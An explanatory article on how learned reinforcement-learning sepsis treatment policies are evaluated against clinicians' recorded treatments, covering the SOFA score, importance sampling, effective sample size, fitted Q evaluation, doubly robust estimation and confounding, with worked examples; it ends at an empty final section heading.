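# Evaluating Learned Sepsis Treatment Policies Against Clinicians' Actual Treatments When Few Patients Die

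## What is being judged, and what can it be compared with?

A learned treatment policy is a rule, derived by a computer from past patients' records, that specifies a treatment for each condition a patient may be in. Since the late 2010s, researchers have derived many such policies for sepsis, a common and often fatal complication of infection, using reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The best known is the AI Clinician, a system for dosing fluids and blood-pressure drugs that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Researchers can't freely test unproven policies on critically ill patients, so they also judge the policies mainly from records, which show the treatments clinicians gave and what happened to the patients afterwards.

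### Sepsis and its treatments

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection goes wrong and damages its own organs. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline, reports about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, intravenous fluid alone no longer maintains the patient's blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

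Besides treating the infection, clinicians support the circulation mainly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Fluid increases the amount of blood returning to the heart. Vasopressors, chiefly norepinephrine, raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Only about half of patients respond to fluid, and too much can injure them, while norepinephrine can disturb the heart's rhythm and starve tissues of blood (*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, 2026).

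The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) leaves much of the dosing open. It suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, and recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure. If circulation is still inadequate after the first fluid, clinicians may give more either liberally or sparingly. A large trial in 2026, ARISE FLUIDS, compared early vasopressors and less fluid with more fluid and later vasopressors. Survival at 90 days was similar, according to a summary from the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, but fluid on the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%). Average results like these don't rule out that the right dose differs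 from patient to patient, and learned policies are meant to exploit such differences.

Heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, is a more contested case. SCCM recommends it for preventing clots in patients with sepsis, and prefers the low-molecular-weight kind to the older unfractionated kind. It is less clear whether heparin also treats sepsis itself. According to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, clinicians first used it that way in 1966, and studies since then have had conflicting results on whether it lowers mortality at 28 days. A randomised trial of full-dose unfractionated heparin in septic shock might have helped to settle the question, but its registry entry, DecenTrialz's *Heparin Anticoagulation in Septic Shock*, lists it as terminated. Liu and colleagues approach the question by using patient records to learn policies for dosing unfractionated heparin in surgical sepsis,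 which sets in after an operation.

### The SOFA score

Researchers need a measure of how ill a patient is to tell whether the patient is getting better. Most use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which European intensive care specialists drafted at a meeting in 1994 and published in 1996. The score gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24, where higher is worse (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*). The table shows the mildest and most severe abnormal bands for each system, using the original thresholds as reported in *Older age and post-traumatic organ failure*, a trauma registry study.

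| Organ system | Measure | 1 point | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in arterial blood relative to oxygen breathed in (mm Hg) | below 400 | below 100, on a ventilator |
| Blood clotting | Platelets (thousands per mm³) | below 150 | below 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 12.0 or more |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure, or drugs to support it | below 70 mm Hg | high-dose drugs |
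| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 13–14 | below 6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | 1.2–1.9 | 5.0 or more, or under 200 mL a day |

The score changes in steps, so platelet counts of 102 and 149 both earn 1 point, while a count of 99 earns 2. Liu and colleagues use this example to argue for a smoothed version. The score also depends partly on treatment. Yu and colleagues note that even a small norepinephrine infusion puts the circulation component at 3 points, and a platelet transfusion can improve the clotting component without any recovery in the patient. The heparin work uses the original score rather than SOFA-2, a 2025 revision that keeps the six systems but changes variables and thresholds. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* describes the revision, which followed an analysis of 3.34 million patient encounters.

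### From a hospital stay to a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs the patient's stay in a particular form, the Markov decision process. Liu, See and colleagues (2020) lay out its parts for intensive care in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. The *state* is the patient's condition at a given time. The *action* is the treatment. A *transition probability* says how likely each next state is, given the present state and the treatment, much as a prognosis does. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the present state contains everything from the past that matters for what comes next. One patient's recorded course then becomes an episode, a sequence of the form

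$$s_0, a_0, r_0;\; s_1, a_1, r_1;\; \ldots$$

in which $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the state, action and reward at step $t$.

A step usually lasts four hours. In their follow-up paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) concede that this is coarse but defend it as a compromise between having enough measurements in each step and catching sudden changes. Episodes in their data average about 14 steps.

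Researchers can define the state in many ways. The AI Clinician uses 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and patient characteristics, and groups moments when patients had similar values into 750 clusters, each of which is one state. Liu and colleagues use only the six SOFA components or, in their simplest model, the total SOFA score. When the state is the total score, a patient with failing kidneys and a patient with failing lungs are in the same state if their totals are equal.

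Researchers define actions by dividing continuous doses into bands. The AI Clinician has five bands for vasopressors and five for fluid, and each combination is an action, which makes 25 in total. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) still uses this grid, with one band for no drug and four that split the non-zero doses at their quartiles. The heparin policies choose among only five actions.

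| Band | Vasopressor, AI Clinician (µg/kg/min) | Fluid, AI Clinician (mL per 4 hours) | Heparin, Liu and colleagues (units/kg/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | up to 0.08 | up to 50 | up to 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 | 1.38–1.88 |
| 3 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 | 1.88–3.5 |
| 4 | above 0.45 | above 530 | above 3.5 |

The reward decides what the policy will aim for. The AI Clinician has a terminal reward, one that arrives only at the end of the episode: +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. Liu and colleagues use a stepwise reward, the fall in the SOFA score over each step:

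$$r_t = \mathrm{SOFA}(s_t) - \mathrm{SOFA}(s_{t+1})$$

If a patient's score goes from 8 to 6, then up to 7, then down to 5, the rewards are +2, −1 and +2. They add up to 3, the first score minus the last. For the step before a death, the reward is −15 instead. A stepwise reward gives the computer something to learn from every four hours, even if all the patients survive. Komorowski and colleagues instead chose 90-day survival because it is what matters to patients. They point to trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse long-term survival.

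### Learning a policy from records

A policy, written $\pi$, specifies a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, in every state. It resembles a clinical protocol, but it can have separate rules for far more kinds of patient than a paper one. Clinicians follow no single written policy, so researchers estimate one from the data and call it the behaviour policy. For example, if clinicians withheld heparin in 60 of 100 recorded steps in a given state, the behaviour policy assigns "no heparin" a probability of 0.6 in that state.

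Most of the sepsis work finds its policy by way of a Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the learned estimate of the total future reward that follows treatment $a$ in state $s$. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, write the relation that makes it possible to learn one:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

The value of a treatment in a given state, called its Q-value, is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards can count for less. Suppose a heparin dose is followed by a one-point fall in SOFA, which earns a reward of 1. If the best treatment in the next state has an estimated value of 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the estimate from this record for that dose in that state is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Once the estimates settle, the learned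 policy picks the treatment with the highest Q-value in each state.

In a game, a learning program can test its estimates by playing on. In offline reinforcement learning it has only a fixed set of records, and those show outcomes only for treatments that clinicians actually gave. For a treatment they rarely gave to similar patients the Q-value is an extrapolation, and a policy that always takes the highest value tends to seek out extrapolations that happen to be too high. At the other extreme, Pei and colleagues observe, imitating clinicians stays close to the evidence but only reproduces current practice. The algorithms in the heparin work handle this tension differently:

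- Q-learning moves each estimate towards the observed reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state, with no special guard against treatments the records lack.
- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the policy to treatments close to those in the records.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty that pushes down the values of treatments that seldom appear in the records.

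Liu and colleagues also train two deep versions of Q-learning, DQN and double DQN, which replace the table of Q-values with a neural network.

### The records and the first policies

Nearly all of this work draws on a few American databases. MIMIC-III covers more than 60,000 intensive care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers patients at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and its recent version 3.1 runs from 2008 to 2022, according to *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*. The public eICU database pools data from many hospitals that use the same remote monitoring system. It is related to the much larger eICU Research Institute database (eRI), which has over 3.3 million patients.

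The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, and its developers then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals in eRI. Some of the same researchers had applied deep reinforcement learning to sepsis a year earlier, in Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, but the 2018 AI Clinician paper drew the wide attention and much of the criticism. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients in eRI received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time. Replying to critics, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and that they had evaluated it only on past records.

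The heparin study is smaller, with 5,896 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU. Liu and colleagues trained and validated their policies on the 4,012 who had abdominal surgery and kept the 1,884 who had other operations as an external test set.

### Confounding

In records of this kind, sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so a treatment that does nothing can look deadly. Statisticians call this systematic error confounding. It occurs when a third factor, here the severity of illness, influences both the treatment and the outcome.

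A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Clinicians give a drug that has no effect to 200 of 1,000 mildly ill patients and 800 of 1,000 severely ill patients. With or without the drug, 5% of the mildly ill and 40% of the severely ill die. Deaths therefore number 10 + 320 = 330 among the 1,000 treated patients and 40 + 80 = 120 among the 1,000 untreated patients, so the drug appears to almost triple mortality. The same bias favors a policy of never treating. Komorowski and colleagues explain that when an evaluation of such a policy keeps only the patients who received no drugs, it keeps the healthiest ones, and the policy looks better than it is.

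Comparing patients in the same state removes the distortion only to the extent that the state includes the information clinicians acted on. For example, a doctor may withhold heparin because a surgical wound is bleeding, which no SOFA component measures directly. A policy given only SOFA scores may be unable to distinguish that patient from one who is not bleeding.

### Value and agreement

Evaluations of learned policies tend to mix two questions. One is whether patients would do better under the policy. This is its *value*, the total reward that patients would accumulate on average if the policy chose their treatments:

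$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Wu and colleagues report a survival rate of 97.81% for their policy against 83.26% for clinicians, which is a claim about value. The policy treated no patients, so the 97.81% is an estimate, and it is only as reliable as the off-policy evaluation method that produced it.

The other question is whether the policy resembles what clinicians did. This resemblance is called *agreement*, and anyone with the records can measure it. In eRI, clinicians' doses came very close to the AI Clinician's suggestion 58% of the time for vasopressors and 36% for fluids. In 513 of the AI Clinician's 750 patient states, more than 5% of the recorded treatments matched its recommendation.

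High agreement with clinicians does not imply high value, because a policy that copied them perfectly would save no patient they would have lost. To do either better or worse than clinicians, a policy has to recommend different treatments at least some of the time. Agreement still affects how well a policy can be evaluated, because the records contain little evidence about treatments that clinicians almost never gave.

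The abstract of the 2018 paper reports that the AI Clinician's choices had a higher estimated value than clinicians' choices, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its advice. The second finding infers the policy's value from clinicians' agreement with it, and confounding can bias that inference. Liu and colleagues also infer value from agreement, but they do so by sorting clinicians' episodes into good and bad ones and counting it in a policy's favour when it resembles the good ones. Their inference holds only if the treatment is the reason the good episodes went well.

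## How can records show what an untried policy would have achieved?

Off-policy evaluation uses data from other people's decisions to estimate how well a policy would do. For sepsis, the data are episodes of treatment by clinicians. Importance sampling gives some episodes more weight so that together they resemble what the learned policy would have produced. Fitted Q evaluation instead trains a model to predict the rewards the policy would earn, and doubly robust estimation corrects such a model with weighted episodes. None of these methods can remove confounding by information missing from the state, however many episodes there are.

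### Importance sampling

The calculation starts with a ratio for each step of a recorded episode:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. If clinicians gave a certain dose to 30% of patients in a given state and the learned policy would give it with a probability of 90%, the ratio is 3. The product of the ratios over all the steps is the episode's importance weight:

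$$w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T_i-1} \rho_{i,t}$$

A weight of 3 means that such an episode would be three times as common if the learned policy chose the treatments. Let $G_i$ be the return of episode $i$, which is the sum of its discounted rewards. The two standard estimates of the policy's value are then

$$\hat V_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat V_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

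Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of episodes, and weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the total weight. Yu and Huang (2023) explain in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that the ordinary estimate is unbiased, so its errors would average out over many datasets, but it can be far off in any one of them. The weighted estimate varies less, and its bias disappears as the number of episodes grows. It also stays between the lowest and highest returns in the records, while the ordinary estimate can exceed any return a patient could achieve.

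In an invented example, four patients each have two treatment steps, and at each step clinicians either give heparin or don't. The reward is the undiscounted fall in the SOFA score. Clinicians give heparin with probability 0.5, and the learned policy gives it with probability 0.75. The ratio of the policy's probability to the clinicians' is therefore 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for a step with heparin and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for a step without it.

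| Episode | Treatments | Rewards | Return | Weight | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | heparin, heparin | +2, +2 | 4 | 2.25 | 9.00 |
| B | heparin, none | +1, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | none, none | +1, +1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| D | none, none | 0, −1 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total | | | 6 | 3.50 | 10.00 |

The clinicians' average return is 6/4 = 1.5. The ordinary estimate for the learned policy is 10/4 = 2.5, and the weighted estimate is 10/3.5 = 2.86. Both estimates are higher than the clinicians' average, but this result depends on patient A, who has 64% of the total weight. If A's score had not improved, the weighted estimate would be 0.29, below the clinicians' average, which would fall to 0.5.

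Importance sampling needs overlap as well as a good enough state. Clinicians must sometimes have given each treatment in every state where the learned policy might choose it. Importance sampling also needs an accurate estimate of the behaviour policy, because the true one is unknown. Small errors in this estimate multiply across steps. For example, if the estimated probabilities of the recorded treatments are 10% too high at each of ten steps, the episode's weight is too small by a factor of about 2.6.

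Researchers can partly check the weights by testing covariate balance. Correct weights should make patients who received different treatments similar in the characteristics that influenced treatment. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) applied this check to sepsis data and found that balance was achievable for only about the first two time steps. Balance improved when there were fewer possible treatments. The paper also found that two common adjustments to the weights, capping them and dividing by their total, do not work for this check because they introduce bias.

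### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how unevenly the weights are spread:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is $n$ when all $n$ weights are equal and 1 when one episode has all the weight. In the example it is 3.5² / (2.25² + 0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 12.25/5.75, or about 2.1, so the four episodes carry about as much information as two equally weighted ones.

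The problem is worst for a deterministic policy, which always gives the same treatment in a given state. Any recorded treatment that differs from the policy's choice has a ratio of zero, and a single zero removes the whole episode from the estimate. If clinicians choose the policy's treatment 60% of the time at each of ten steps, only 0.6¹⁰ of episodes, or about 6 in 1,000, match throughout. In a group of 1,884 patients, the size of the heparin study's external test set, about 11 would remain, and perhaps one or two of them would have died. At 14 steps, the average length of an episode in the AI Clinician's data, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would match.

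To keep more episodes, researchers often soften the policy. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, let the policy follow its own choice 90% of the time and draw from the clinicians' estimated probabilities the other 10%. A mismatch then multiplies the weight by 0.1 instead of zero. In the ten-step example, this raises the expected effective sample size only from about 6 to about 13 per 1,000 episodes. The softened policy also differs slightly from the one the researchers set out to evaluate.

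Another remedy is to cap large weights or ratios. This keeps a few patients from dominating the estimate, but it introduces bias because those patients then count less than they should.

### Step length

The number of decisions in an episode depends on the length of the time steps researchers choose. A 40-hour stay has five eight-hour steps, ten four-hour steps or forty one-hour steps. If agreement stayed at 60% per step, about 78 episodes in 1,000 would match the policy at every step with eight-hour steps, and practically none would with one-hour steps. Agreement might not stay the same, though, because a drug running in one hour will often still be running in the next.

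Sun and Tang measured the effect on 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, using 15% of them as a test set. Their reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting in the evaluation, so a policy's value is its estimated survival rate in percent. The clinicians' value is 94.09. The table shows policies they trained and tested at the same step length, using a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour based on similar patients.

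| Step length | Effective sample size | Share of test stays | Estimated survival (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 1.7% | 95.8% (93.5–97.9) |
| 2 hours | 81 | 3.0% | 95.2% (92.6–97.1) |
| 4 hours | 162 | 5.9% | 94.9% (92.5–96.7) |
| 8 hours | 306 | 11.1% | 94.1% (92.0–95.7) |

The effective sample size roughly doubles each time the step length doubles. This is partly because Sun and Tang selected only policies with effective sample sizes of at least 40, 60, 145 and 275 at the four step lengths. But the largest values they found on the validation data also rose, from about 80 with one-hour steps to over 350 with eight-hour steps. The pattern had exceptions. When they used a neural network to model clinicians' behaviour during training, the selected policy had an effective sample size of 160 with one-hour steps and only 67 with four-hour steps. All the intervals in the table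 include the clinicians' 94.09, so none of these policies is clearly better than current practice.

Longer time steps make the evaluation steadier, partly because they describe treatment in less detail. An eight-hour step records how much fluid a patient received in total, but not whether it came before or after the blood pressure fell. Sun and Tang favour policies learned with one- or two-hour steps overall, even though shorter steps give smaller effective samples.

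Their validation results also show why researchers should be suspicious of high estimates. Estimated survival was close to 100% for the policies with the smallest effective sample sizes, and declined as the effective sample size grew. A researcher who picked the policy with the highest estimate would tend to choose one whose estimate was based on very few relevant patients.

### Fitted Q evaluation

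Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids importance weights by learning a Q-function for the policy under test. The procedure resembles Q-learning, with one important difference. Q-learning assumes that the best treatment will follow in the next state, whereas FQE assumes that the policy under test will choose it:

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_{t+1})\, \hat Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

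Researchers repeat this update over all the recorded steps until the values settle. They then average the predictions for the states in which patients started:

$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_{i,0})\,\hat Q(s_{i,0},a)$$

The four episodes above are enough for a worked example if the model treats all patients at the same step as being in the same state. At the second step, patient A received heparin and scored 2 points. Patients B, C and D did not receive it and scored an average of (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0. The policy gives heparin with a probability of 0.75, so the value of the second step is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5.

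A and B received heparin at the first step and earned an average of 1.5 there. Adding the later 1.5 gives heparin a Q-value of 3. C and D did not receive it and earned an average of 0.5, so withholding heparin has a Q-value of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The policy's estimated value is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.75.

All four patients contributed, including those whose treatment the policy would rarely choose. But the entire estimate for heparin at the second step comes from patient A, who was already improving when that step began. In the model, the whole improvement counts as an effect of the drug. A more detailed state could separate patients who were improving from those who were not, but would leave fewer patients in each state.

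FQE also needs overlap, but a lack of it is harder to detect. In importance sampling, missing evidence shows up as extreme weights and a small effective sample size, whereas FQE can extrapolate to treatments that clinicians rarely gave and still produce narrow uncertainty intervals. Researchers also have to choose a model flexible enough to represent the true values. Each prediction builds on predictions for later states, so errors can spread backwards through the episode.

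### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses weighted episodes to correct them. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the model's value for state $s$ when the learned policy chooses, and let $w_{i,t}$ be the product of the ratios up to and including step $t$. The estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_{i,0}) + \sum_t \gamma^t w_{i,t}\Big(r_{i,t} + \gamma \hat V(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\Big)\right]$$

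The expression in round brackets is the model's error at one step, which is the reward plus the value of the next state, minus the model's prediction. When the predictions are good, the weights amplify only small errors. Many studies use a weighted form that divides the weights at each step by their total.

Suppose that, in the four-patient example, the model's Q-values at the first step are all one point too high. FQE then gives 3.75 instead of 2.75. The errors at the first step are −0.5, −1.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for A to D, and the weights are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The products of error and weight add up to −4, so the average correction across the four patients is −1. The corrections at the second step cancel out, so the doubly robust estimate is 3.75 − 1 = 2.75, the same value FQE gives without the error.

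With enough data and overlap, a doubly robust estimate is right if either the Q-function or the behaviour policy is right. That guarantee fails if both are wrong, and both will be wrong if the state leaves out something that influenced treatment and outcome. When a few patients hold most of the weight, the correction to the Q-function's estimate also depends on those few.

The choice of estimator can change the conclusion drawn from the same records. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used MIMIC-III sepsis records to compare always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, on an outcome for which lower values are better. One estimator, DRL, gave 66.29 for always and 67.15 for never, with overlapping intervals, showing no clear difference. A new estimator, LURE, which allows for unrecorded actions, gave 62.10 and 68.63, with intervals that did not overlap, showing a clear advantage for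 giving fluid.

### From expected return to survival rate

A return is hard to interpret when the reward mixes several things. Wu and colleagues rewarded survival with 24 points and death with −24, and added 0.6 points for every point by which the SOFA score fell. By doubly robust estimation, their policy had an expected return of 23.63, against 14.11 for clinicians. To turn these returns into the survival rates of 97.81% and 83.26%, they first learned a Q-function for clinicians' actual decisions. They grouped patients by expected return, rounded to whole numbers, and calculated the share of survivors in each group:

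$$S(v) = \frac{\text{survivors with expected return } v}{\text{all patients with expected return } v}$$

This produces a curve that rises with expected return, and a policy's survival rate is the curve's value at that policy's estimated return.

Converting a return into a survival rate requires an assumption beyond those of the evaluation. The curve describes patients whom clinicians treated, some of whom had high expected returns partly because they were less ill. Using it to estimate survival under a new policy assumes that an average patient under that policy would survive as often as those healthier patients did under clinicians. An error in the estimated return also causes an error in the estimated survival rate.

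The published table shows how much a policy's estimated survival rate depends on the curve used to convert its return. Wu and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each set of patient variables. They report that one policy using all 45 variables had a return of 21.52, which they converted to 89.35% survival. Another, using 37 selected variables, had a lower return of 20.92 but a higher estimated survival rate of 94.29%.

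Taken literally, 97.81% survival would mean that mortality falls from 16.7% to 2.2%, preventing about 87% of deaths. That is a surprisingly large effect for better dosing of fluids and vasopressors. The ARISE FLUIDS trial changed the balance between the same treatments and found similar survival.

Yu and Huang's *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, from the same year, reported a more modest gain, with an estimated mortality of 11.3% for its best policy and 14.5% for clinicians. Here too, small differences in return are a poor guide to survival. One policy has a slightly higher doubly robust value than clinicians (−0.0253 against −0.0294) but also a slightly higher estimated mortality (14.7% against 14.5%), though the gap is well within the stated margins of error.

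### What evaluations report now

Researchers still use weighted importance sampling. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used it to compare a model's recommendations with clinicians' treatments in 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV. The researchers calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 10,000 new samples from the same patients, with repetition, and recalculating the difference each time. Other studies report several estimators side by side. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* evaluated a policy for fluids and vasopressors with weighted importance sampling, FQE and a weighted doubly robust estimator, and the policy scored above clinicians on all three. This agreement gives some reassurance about the calculations but is weaker evidence that patients would benefit, since all three methods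 use the same records and can share the same confounding.

The November 2026 study by Pei and colleagues shows how a favourable estimate can depend on few patients even when the researchers report their diagnostics openly. In their system, a language model trained on clinicians' choices proposes eight treatments, and a separately trained Q-function picks one, favouring treatments on which its two estimates agree. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, slightly discounted. In 500 held-out patients from MIMIC-III, the policy's doubly robust value was 0.881 and the clinicians' was 0.667, a gain of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). FQE also gave the policy a higher value than clinicians, 0.685 compared with 0.567.

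The effective sample size for this policy was 1.9 out of 500. One patient accounted for about two-thirds of the total weight at the end of the episodes, and the researchers had to cap 47% of the stepwise ratios. For a policy that chose treatments at random, the doubly robust estimate was −1.498, below the worst possible value of −1. Pei and colleagues point out that small departures from clinicians' behaviour add up over a whole stay. Even a model they trained only to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of just 2.5.

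The gain of 0.214 can be traced roughly to two sources. The difference between the two FQE values accounts for 0.118, a little over half. The remaining 0.096 comes from the weighted correction, which raised the learned policy's value by 0.196 and the clinicians' by 0.100. The clinicians' correction uses all 500 patients equally, because every ratio is one when a policy is compared with itself. The learned policy's correction depends on far fewer patients as the episodes go on, and survival or death is known only at the end.

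The clinicians' figures also provide a check on FQE. With equal weights, their doubly robust value should be close to the average outcome in the records. FQE's estimate for the clinicians was about 0.1 lower than that value, and its 95% interval, from 0.553 to 0.581, was well below it. That gap is almost as large as the 0.118 by which FQE favours the new policy. Similar errors in both FQE values could cancel out in the comparison, but nobody can confirm that from the records.

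The size of the gain is another reason for caution. Survival and death are 2 points apart, so a gain of 0.214 would correspond to about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, ignoring the discount, in a group where 15 per 100 died. Pei and colleagues say that their values are not changes in mortality. Their bootstrap resamples the 500 patients but keeps the fitted models fixed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the models.

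In a second evaluation, on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, the researchers ensured adequate overlap by blending each learned policy with the clinicians' estimated policy until the effective sample size at every step was at least 10% of the patients used for this adjustment. The gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero. The clear advantage therefore appeared only in the first evaluation, which had almost no overlap. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because blending also makes a policy more like current practice, and mortality at the Beijing hospital was more than twice as high.

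Very small effective samples are common in this field. Pei and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation with 3.3 effective admissions out of 2,531. More records don't necessarily help. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs against blood clots in stroke patients, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The study cites 10% as a common minimum for reliable importance sampling. Only the eight-hour evaluation in Sun and Tang's table meets that minimum.

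The stroke study also compared a doubly robust estimate with FQE and required them to agree within 0.02. The estimates differed by 0.055 with the original reward and by 0.007 after the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding. This check can expose an unstable estimate, but both estimates may still be wrong when they agree.

### Why withholding treatment can score well

The weights cause the bias in favour of never treating that Komorowski and colleagues described. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues explain in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (2022) that clinicians almost always treat critically ill patients. When the policy under test withholds treatment, these patients' episodes therefore have weights close to zero, so most of the deaths barely count towards the estimate.

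Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and receive no vasopressors, and 5% of them die. The other 200 are critically ill for five steps. Clinicians give them vasopressors with 95% probability at each step, and 40% of them die. Overall mortality is (40 + 80)/1,000 = 12%. The policy under test never gives vasopressors.

The chance that a critically ill patient went untreated for all five steps is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. In practice, all 200 critically ill patients have a weight of zero and the 800 mildly ill patients have a weight of one. Weighted importance sampling therefore estimates the policy's mortality at 5%, less than half the actual figure, even though no critically ill patient in the records went without the drug for all five steps.

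In theory, importance sampling would correct the estimate over enough datasets, because the rare critically ill patients who went untreated would each have a weight of about 3 million. No hospital database is large enough for this correction to happen.

The effective sample size does not reveal the problem here. With 800 equal weights, it is 800 out of 1,000, which looks excellent. The average weight is a better clue, because it should be about 1 and is only 0.8. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, so this shortfall does not show in its estimate.

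A further complication is that doctors and families sometimes agree to withdraw vasopressors and keep a dying patient comfortable, and the databases often do not mark such cases. According to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), published estimates of the share of intensive care deaths that follow withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment range from 0% to 84%. Nanayakkara and colleagues saw a likely sign of such withdrawals in MIMIC-III. Among patients who died, clinicians gave vasopressors about 40% of the time on average, but vasopressor use dropped rapidly in the last ten hours, while the learned policies kept recommending them.

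A policy of no treatment scores high when the data include few comfort-care patients and lower when they include many, because those patients' final steps match the policy and end in death. Neither score measures what would happen if doctors withheld the drug from a patient they were trying to save.

### Advising only where clinicians differ

One way to address the problem of overlap is to evaluate a policy that makes fewer decisions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this for patients with low blood pressure in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*. They searched 102,844 time points in the records and found 19 "decision regions", groups of similar patients whom clinicians had treated differently. In these regions, the policy chooses between no treatment, fluid, vasopressors or both. Everywhere else, it leaves the decision to normal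 practice.

The policy can therefore differ from clinicians at only a few points, and only by choosing treatments that a reasonable number of similar patients received. The researchers also counted an unbroken stay in one region as a single decision, which shortened the episodes. They learned three policies, each with a different reward. All three had better estimated values than clinicians, with effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts on the same data had effective sample sizes of a few hundred episodes or fewer.

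Such an evaluation can't show whether a treatment that clinicians hardly ever give would be better, and the policies don't specify doses. But this kind of evaluation makes the no-treatment failure less likely, because every region where the policy can recommend no treatment includes untreated patients.

Confounding remains a problem because clinicians may have had reasons for treating apparently similar patients differently. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way of saving some of these patients, and that the algorithm therefore learned that treatment brings little benefit. They also read the clinical notes of 50 patients whose treatment had differed from the policies' recommendations. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing a vasopressor as tolerated,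 but no reasons for the specific decisions.

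## Why do whole-episode outcomes say little when few patients die?

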